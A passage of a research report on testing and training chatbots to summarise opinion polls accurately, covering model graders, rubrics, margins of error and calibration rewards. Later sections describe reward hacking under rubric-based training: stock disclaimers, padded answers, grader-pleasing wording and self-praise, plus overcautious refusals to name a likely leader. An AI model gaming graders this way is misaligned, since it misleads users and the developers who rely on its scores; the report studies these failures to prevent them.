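A model could also avoid all three distortions by saying almost nothing. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), which tests whether models' answers stick to a given document, uses an eligibility filter to stop models from gaming the score with such answers. The poll test could require answers to include both parties' shares. FACTS also keeps 859 of its 1,719 examples private, which makes it harder for developers to tune a model to the test. A generator can go further by creating new polls for every run.

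FACTS won't show whether "ahead" is justified, though, because the prompts for the updated version in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) avoid mathematical reasoning.

Figures are easier to check. *Nomad* (2026) describes a program that extracts every number from a report and searches for it in the cited sources, without using a model. But *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* warns that a made-up number can match an unrelated one by chance. If a summary put party D on 12%, the program would match it to party C's 12% in the invented poll. The poll test should therefore check each number together with its party and date.

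### How reliable are model graders?

A program can check the figures, but not whether "A has edged in front" means "slightly ahead". Developers usually give that job to another model. The best-known example is HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of health advice, which uses a rubric (a list of separate criteria). According to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with points for good features and deductions for bad ones. GPT-4.1 then checked which criteria each answer met, and it agreed with physicians about as closely as they agreed with one another.

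That is a fairly low standard, because physicians often disagree. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, two physicians gave the same verdict on 75.6% of 911 items. *MeditronFO* (2026) found that an open model, Gemma-4-31B, agreed with HealthBench's physicians slightly more than the physicians agreed with one another. Graders should disagree less about most poll criteria, because anyone can look up or calculate the answer.

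Grading one criterion at a time seems to work better than asking for an overall mark. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), scores from separate criteria correlated at 0.54 with physicians' scores, compared with 0.26 for a model's general judgement. The reported p-values imply only about 50 cases, so the true difference could be much smaller.

*PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) provides better evidence against overall marks. Nguyen and Bagci changed five numbers in each of 60 research papers so that they contradicted the rest of the paper, then had three Claude models review the papers. More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, while about one in ten reviews of the unaltered papers happened to quote the same values. Yet the average score fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100. For two of the three models, the drop was smaller than the usual difference between two reviews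 of the same unaltered paper.

A rubric can also miss an error that none of its criteria cover. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted one medical error in each answer and graded the answer with and without it. Most often, the score didn't change. On HealthBench, the original answer scored higher 59.9% of the time, counting each tie as half. Guessing would give 50%. Wrong doses and thresholds were among the errors the rubric was worst at detecting, although clinicians agreed that they mattered.

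Criteria written for a particular question did better than general ones (61% against 54%), so "Puts party A on 34%" is a better criterion than "The figures are accurate". Medical experts have to guess which facts an answer might get wrong, but a program that generates a poll has all its figures and can write a criterion for each.

Farrow and colleagues also tried adding criteria for the types of error they had planted. The grader then often flagged real studies as fabricated, especially those published after its training ended. It would probably make the same mistake with recent polls, so a grader needs a copy of the poll report and an instruction to ignore what it learned about polls in training.

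Model graders catch some numerical errors less reliably than others, even when they have the evidence. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) gave models real claims with evidence and altered the numbers in the true ones. GPT-5 rejected 89% of the claims when a random number replaced the right one, but only 33% when a minus sign made a percentage negative. The second figure comes from only 51 claims, but a grader that overlooks signs could miss a fall reported as a rise.

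Some models also rejected accurate approximations. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 83% of the original true claims, but only 44% when a correct range, such as "between 20 and 30 percent" for 25, replaced the exact figure. Such graders might mark "about a third" as an error when the poll has 34%. Giving models examples of altered claims helped only partly. With examples, Qwen3-32B rejected 76% of the claims with negative numbers, up from 43%, but it accepted only 44% of the accurate ranges, down from 62%. All these models are more than a year old, and newer graders may do better.

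Having a program check the numbers is safer. Nguyen and Bagci compared ways of checking figures that AI writers had added to research papers. Recalculating the figures from the raw data caught 12 of 13 errors, while searching for them among stored results caught one. Searching would work better on polls, because most figures in a summary are copied from the poll, but the margin of error on a lead usually has to be calculated.

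A program that recalculates figures can still pass a wrong one if it calculates something slightly different from what the sentence describes. In the invented poll, Party A's published share is 34%, but it has 38% of the voters who named a party. A program that left out undecided voters would therefore pass "Party A is on 38%".

*ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) had models turn whole rubrics into programs. On HealthBench, the best program picked the better of two answers 53% of the time, compared with 52% for a model grading the written criteria and 64% for GPT-5.5 judging without a rubric. The paper notes that a criterion such as "does not overstate certainty" is too vague to check without a judge. In the poll test the criterion is specific, because the lead and the sample size determine how certain the wording can be. Someone should still inspect the code, since one of the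 paper's programs had a maximum score of 20 but points that added up to only 19.

Where the test needs a model grader, the criteria should be yes-or-no questions. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers on rating scales while keeping the description of each level. The reversal changed the verdicts by more than random variation between runs would explain in 30 of 35 combinations of grader and test. It also seems better to ask whether a summary mentions the margin than whether it omits it, because *RubricHub* (2026) reports that graders are less accurate on criteria that describe faults.

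Using several graders helps less than you might expect. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), running the same grader three times and taking the majority verdict raised accuracy by only one to three percentage points. Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three other models were tested on 92 HealthBench items that one grader had got wrong, and they repeated its verdict 56% of the time, about twice as often as if their errors were independent.

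Agreement between graders is weak evidence that they are right. Anthropic's main grader agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of even-handedness verdicts, while human graders agreed on 85%. But Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

Grader errors matter most when the distortion is rare. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), the most accurate grader disagreed with a person on 10% to 14% of the sentences it checked against a source. Suppose a grader misses 10% of the summaries that contain a distortion and wrongly flags 10% of those that don't. If a model omits uncertainty in 30% of its summaries, the measured rate will be 34%, which is close enough to be useful. If it invents figures in 2% of its summaries, the measured rate will be about 12%, and most of the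 summaries flagged will be false alarms. A tester should therefore have people grade a few hundred summaries, estimate the grader's error rates and correct for them.

### The test has a margin of error too

If a model omits uncertainty in 30% of 400 summaries, the margin of error on that rate is 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 400), or about 4.5 points. If a second model omits it in 35% of as many summaries, the margin on the difference between the two is about 6.5 points. The 5-point difference is smaller than that margin, so ranking the first model above the second would be the kind of unsupported ordering the test is meant to detect.

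The real margin is probably wider, because four summaries of the same report aren't independent. If their results have a correlation of 0.3, the margin grows from 4.5 to 6.2. Writing more reports would be better than asking for more summaries of each one.

Comparing the models summary by summary can narrow the margin of error on the difference between them. Suppose both models omit uncertainty in mostly the same cases, but the first alone omits it in 5% of cases and the second alone in 10%. The formula for a lead then gives a margin of 3.8 points (before allowing for the repeated reports), so the same 5-point difference exceeds it.

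Anthropic described four models as similar in even-handedness when they scored between 94% and 97%. If all 1,350 prompt pairs were independent, the margin of error on the 3-point difference would be about 1.6 points, which would be good evidence that the top model was ahead. But if the answers within each of the 150 topics were all alike, the margin would be about 4.7 points, and the difference could be due to chance. Anthropic doesn't report how alike the answers were, so its caution seems sensible.

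More summaries also won't correct a biased grader. Quadrupling the poll test to 1,600 independent summaries would halve the 4.5-point margin of error, but a grader that reads "edged in front" as "about even" would keep making that mistake.

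## Which guidelines could models be trained on, and what could go wrong?

A rule that works well in a test can be a poor one to train on. For example, a test only measures how often a chatbot gives the margin of error, while training makes the behavior it rewards more likely. A model rewarded for giving the margin could learn to attach one to every figure, even in polls that can't support one.

### From a rule to a training signal

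Developers can write a rule down as a principle, give the model example answers that follow it, or grade the model's own answers against it.

Anthropic and OpenAI already publish principles for their models. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the character Anthropic wants its model to have, and write that the document "plays a crucial role in our training process". One of its standards of honesty, quoted in *Model Integrity and Character*, is that Claude "tries to have calibrated uncertainty in claims". The October 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, lists "expressing uncertainty" and "attempting to avoid factual and reasoning errors" among the ways to limit the harm from a model's errors (OpenAI, 2025).

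According to an outline in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, an earlier version of the spec gave the rule on expressing uncertainty less authority than the rule against factual errors. This matters for polls because an answer with the right figures but no margin of error breaks only the weaker rule. A model also can't tell from principles this general whether a 2-point lead is big enough to mention.

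Example answers can be more specific. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* describes work by Eikema and colleagues in which fine-tuning, or training on example answers, improved the calibration of a model's hedges. But no set of examples can cover every combination of lead and sample size, so a model may copy the cautious phrases without learning when to use them.

Training a model on grades of its own answers is a form of reinforcement learning. In a common version, the model writes a group of answers to one question, a grader scores each, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. With a rubric, an answer's score is the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight. Suppose wording the lead correctly has a weight of 3, using only supported figures 3, explaining the uncertainty 2 and giving the dates 1. An answer that only omits the dates scores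 8/9, or 0.89, and one that only gets the lead wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. If the group averages 0.75, training makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used this method to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical questions. Another model wrote most of the rubrics from reference answers. In one comparison on HealthBench, the test of health advice, the model scored 35.9% after training with rubrics. It scored 31.7% after training with a grader that gave each answer an overall mark against a reference answer, and 20.4% after training on experts' example answers. Criteria written for each question worked better than a fixed list of criteria such as "response is concise".

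The gap between 35.9% and 20.4% probably overstates the advantage of rubrics. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in training and, at least in the main evaluation, in the test, so some of the gain could come from learning what that grader scores highly. Rubrics also beat overall marks given without a reference answer on a multiple-choice science test, where style matters little, but by only up to 7%, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

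In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) turned 130,000 user requests into checklists of yes-or-no questions. A large model scored answers on each item, and a program also checked the items that allowed an exact check. They then trained a small model to prefer the higher-scoring of two answers. This was the only method they tried that improved results on all five benchmarks. The gain was 6 points on one test of following instructions.

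### Rewarding the right amount of confidence

Rubrics treat a claim as right or wrong, but A's lead in the invented poll is 78% likely to be real. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model to state its confidence as well as its answer. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared gap between the stated confidence and that 1 or 0. The model earns the highest average reward by choosing the most likely answer and stating the true probability that it is correct.

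This method would suit polls if a program also invented the elections. The program would choose each party's true support, draw 1,000 imaginary voters and show the model only the resulting poll. For the invented poll, answering "A, 78%" would earn 0.61 on average, compared with 0.56 for "A, 100%" and 0.53 for "A, 50%".

But the program's mix of elections would affect what the model learns. If the true leads had a standard deviation of only 2 points around zero, a 2-point poll lead would mean a 68% chance that A was ahead, not 78%.

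Damani and colleagues tested the method on factual questions, after removing some of the paragraphs needed to answer them. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were correct. Ordinary right-or-wrong training gave an error of 0.37, while the new reward gave 0.03 with almost the same accuracy (62.1% against 63.0%). With the new reward, the error rose to 0.21 on six other sets of questions, so a model trained on tidy invented polls might be less well calibrated on a long news story.

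In an earlier method, described in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) first taught Llama 2 7B to write paragraphs with statements of confidence. They then rewarded paragraphs that helped a simulated reader assign a high probability to the right answer to a related question. The trained model was much better calibrated than models trained for factual accuracy and about as accurate, and human evaluations confirmed this.

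The two methods penalize overconfidence differently. Band and colleagues use the logarithm of the reader's probability as the reward. A summary that leaves the reader 99% sure A is ahead would receive −1.02 on average, while one that leaves the reader 50% sure would receive −0.69, so calling the race even is the smaller mistake. With the squared penalty, naming A with complete confidence scores slightly better than naming A at 50%. A developer would have to decide which mistake is worse before choosing a formula.

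More recent work uses a more detailed training signal. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) assigns a confidence to each claim in an answer, because a single figure doesn't fit a long text. Answers about polls need separate confidences because the published shares are certain, but the order of the parties may not be. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) reviews several other methods. One of them, from *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), trains models to match the confidence they express to the consistency of their own answers.

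Most of this research is about a model's uncertainty about its own answer, and none of these studies used polls. Du and colleagues, who studied clinical summaries, suggest fine-tuning and uncertainty-aware rewards for handling uncertainty already in the source, but only as future work.

### Which rules make good targets?

The table shows how suitable the main guidelines are as training targets. "With a calculator" means the model should be able to run the calculation as code.

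| Guideline | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Don't add decimals or figures the source doesn't support | Good | Following it never makes an answer longer |
| Don't turn a poll into a forecast | Good | The mistake is the same whatever the figures are |
| Leave out subgroups of fewer than 100 people | Good | The limit is fixed, if the source gives the subgroup's size |
| Identify opt-in polls and don't calculate a sampling margin for them | Good | It depends on one fact about the poll |
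| Give the undecided share | Good if it exceeds the lead | It matters most in close races |
| Word a lead according to its size | With a calculator | The wording depends on the shares and the sample size |
| Don't report chance movement as change | With a calculator | The model needs the margin on the difference between two polls |
| Give the margin of error on the lead | With a calculator | The published margin usually covers one share |
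| Summarise several recent polls | With a calculator and a search tool | The model has to find comparable polls before averaging them |
| List every fact about the method | Poor | It rewards long answers |
| Check that the question was balanced | Poor | Graders will disagree, so the model learns one grader's taste |
| Drop pollsters who won't disclose their methods | Poor | The facts change after training ends |
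| Don't make a poll the headline | Poor | A chatbot has no front page |

Most of the good targets are prohibitions. One experiment by Gunjal and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that these help, since removing the criteria about pitfalls left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the model writing the rubrics couldn't anticipate the most important mistakes. That should be less of a problem for polls, since researchers have spent decades listing what reporters get wrong.

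Models need a calculator to describe leads because training rewards whatever wording works most often. Without one, a model could learn that a 4-point lead means "slightly ahead" whatever the sample size. A chatbot may also skip the arithmetic when giving a quick one-line answer.

A rule that models must list every fact about a poll's method is the easiest to check but one of the worst to train on. It would be better to train models to give the poll's dates and the pollster's name in every answer, and the other details if the user asks.

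### What could go wrong?

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on side effects. Reward hacking means raising the score without improving the answer. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with medical and science rubrics, then had three stronger models judge the results.

About 90% of the weight in those rubrics went to criteria that rewarded an answer for including something. During training, the share of these criteria that the model met rose from 28% to 43%, while its score for avoiding errors and unwanted content fell from 52% to 50%. Mahmoud and colleagues note that a model can satisfy a safety criterion by adding a standard disclaimer.

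With polls, the disclaimer would be a margin of error on every figure, as in "34% (±3.1), 32% (±3.1), 12% (±3.1)". This looks careful but encourages readers to compare the 2-point lead with 3.1, which is the wrong margin for a lead. A developer could instead reward models for giving only the margin on the lead, and only when the lead is small enough to need it. But readers may then take a missing margin as a sign of certainty, and even a 10-point lead can be wrong because of total error.

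A model trained mainly on close races could also learn to **call a race tied when one candidate probably leads**. Suppose training penalises both announcing a false lead and withholding a true one. The model should then announce a lead when the odds that it is real exceed the penalty for a false lead divided by the penalty for a missed one. A lead that only just passes the usual 95% test is 97.5% likely to be real, or odds of 39 to 1, so a grader that requires this test is in effect penalising a false lead 39 times as heavily as a missed one. If the penalty were only 3 times as heavy, the model should announce A's lead, because the odds that it is real are about 3.5 to 1.

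The remedy is to train models on as many clear leads as close ones, penalise false ties, and give full marks for a middle phrase such as "slightly ahead in this poll, but not clearly". Models would then report more false leads. If a chatbot announced a hundred leads like A's, about 22 would be false, even if sampling error were the only problem.

A model can easily learn to attach a sampling margin to an opt-in poll if most of the polls it was trained on used random samples. To prevent this, the developer could include pairs of reports that differ only in how the pollster found the respondents, and give no marks to an answer that invents a margin. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scoring rule for questions about images. An answer that fails one essential criterion gets zero reward, however well it does on the others.

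If an invented margin earns the whole answer a zero, the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer invents one, because it learns from differences in score within the group. Many news stories also don't explain how the pollster recruited the sample, so a well-trained chatbot would often have to look it up or say that it doesn't know.

Training on rubrics can also produce **longer answers that make the result harder to find**. Even after Mahmoud and colleagues used a stronger grader in training, the three judges preferred the original model's medical answers on 78% of questions when they judged without the rubric. When they used the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers on 86%. On a 7-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 2.9 for conciseness and 0.9 for factual correctness.

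Viswanathan and colleagues had a related problem in early experiments, when their model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. They added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly, without excessive information. For polls, a program could also check that both parties' shares appear in the first sentence and score any answer over a word limit as zero. But the limit would leave less room for caveats, and the model might omit the margin of error first.

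The hardest problem to prevent is **wording tuned to please the grader**. When GPT-4o-mini was the grader in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical training, the strong judges unanimously rejected 39% of the newly earned marks at first and 65% by the end. With a better grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error was giving credit to answers that met only half of a two-part criterion. For example, a grader might give full marks for "explains that the gap is small and can't settle the order" to an answer that only mentions a small gap. Developers should split such criteria, although this makes the rubric longer. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes self-praise as a trick. In a poll summary, this might be "this summary carefully reflects the uncertainty".

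Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, removed a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick would always raise the score. They tracked quality with a stronger grader that was not used in training. On science questions, the standard model's score fell 21.5 points from its peak, compared with 16.4 points when they dropped about half of the criteria. Dropout is inexpensive, but it only reduces the decline. Stopping at the peak would work better. A developer could find the peak by paying for the stronger grader, which cost 20 times as much, or by using a cheaper signal from Mahmoud and colleagues. That signal needs no outside grader and compares the probabilities the trained model gives to the same answers with and without the rubric in its prompt. In their runs, it peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the strong judges' scores.

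Checking answers with a program leaves less room for such tricks. In Yu and colleagues' system, a model extracts a value from the answer without seeing the correct one, and a program compares the two. Hiding the correct value stops the model from reporting what the answer should have contained. This would work well for shares, dates and margins in polls. Checking how the chatbot describes a lead would still require a model grader or a fixed list of phrases, and a fixed list would make the chatbot's answers sound alike.

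### Does hedging make answers less useful?

A chatbot that always replies "it's too close to say" is little help to someone who asks who is ahead. Band and colleagues make a similar point about models that decline to answer, since the user then learns neither the plausible answers nor how likely each one is. In the invented poll, a chatbot that refuses to name a likely leader omits information the poll provides.

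The evidence on readers suggests that specific hedges do little harm. Numerical ranges barely reduced trust in van der Bles and colleagues' experiments, and people who read the calibrated paragraphs in Band and colleagues' study could better judge which claims to believe. However, those paragraphs were about factual questions, and none of this research tested whether people find a chatbot's poll answers more useful with a hedge. The strong judges complained about the length and accuracy of rubric-trained answers, so a short hedge next to the two shares seems a reasonable compromise.

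### What could work without training?

The simplest alternative to training is a system instruction, a standing message that the chatbot receives before every conversation. Du and colleagues provide the best test of this approach. Their instruction to preserve uncertainty helped, but for most medical conditions, the models still either omitted the condition or changed its stated certainty. In summaries for clinicians, the share of all conditions that kept their original certainty rose from 23–24% to 33–42%. In versions for patients, who are more like voters, it rose from 11–18% to only 16–24%.

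The instruction didn't make the models too cautious, since they added extra doubt to fewer than 2% of the conditions they mentioned. The result could differ for polls, because the chatbot often has to add a caveat that the source doesn't contain. Damani and colleagues found that prompting did much less than training to calibrate a model's own confidence. Asking an ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty cut its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. A general request for accuracy backfired in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, so the instruction should name the exact steps, such as calculating the margin on a lead before describing it.

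A calculator could take over those steps. The chatbot would enter the two shares, the number of interviews and the type of sample. For the invented poll, the calculator would return "about even" and a margin of 5.0 points on the lead. For an opt-in poll, it would return a warning and no margin. If the rules changed, developers could correct the calculator in an afternoon, whereas changing a trained habit would take more training. The chatbot would still have to copy the right figures from the page and use the result, and the calculator would not address total error.

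Pollsters and aggregators could make copying easier by publishing each result as structured data, with the margin on the lead and the type of sample in labelled fields. The evidence is indirect but encouraging. Dutch reporters were far more likely to mention uncertainty when the headline figures were ranges, and models in Kwon's experiment kept labelled caveats more often than bracketed ones. The main difficulty is getting dozens of firms to agree on a format. A shared format also wouldn't stop fraud, because a fake pollster can fill in every field.

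Pollsters have to be vetted outside the model, since a new firm may appear after training ends. A chatbot company could use a list of approved firms, as newsrooms do, but someone would have to maintain it, and it would shut out honest newcomers. Such checks also missed Wedgewood for months. A label such as "new firm, no election record" would be fairer to newcomers and would have applied to Wedgewood from the start.
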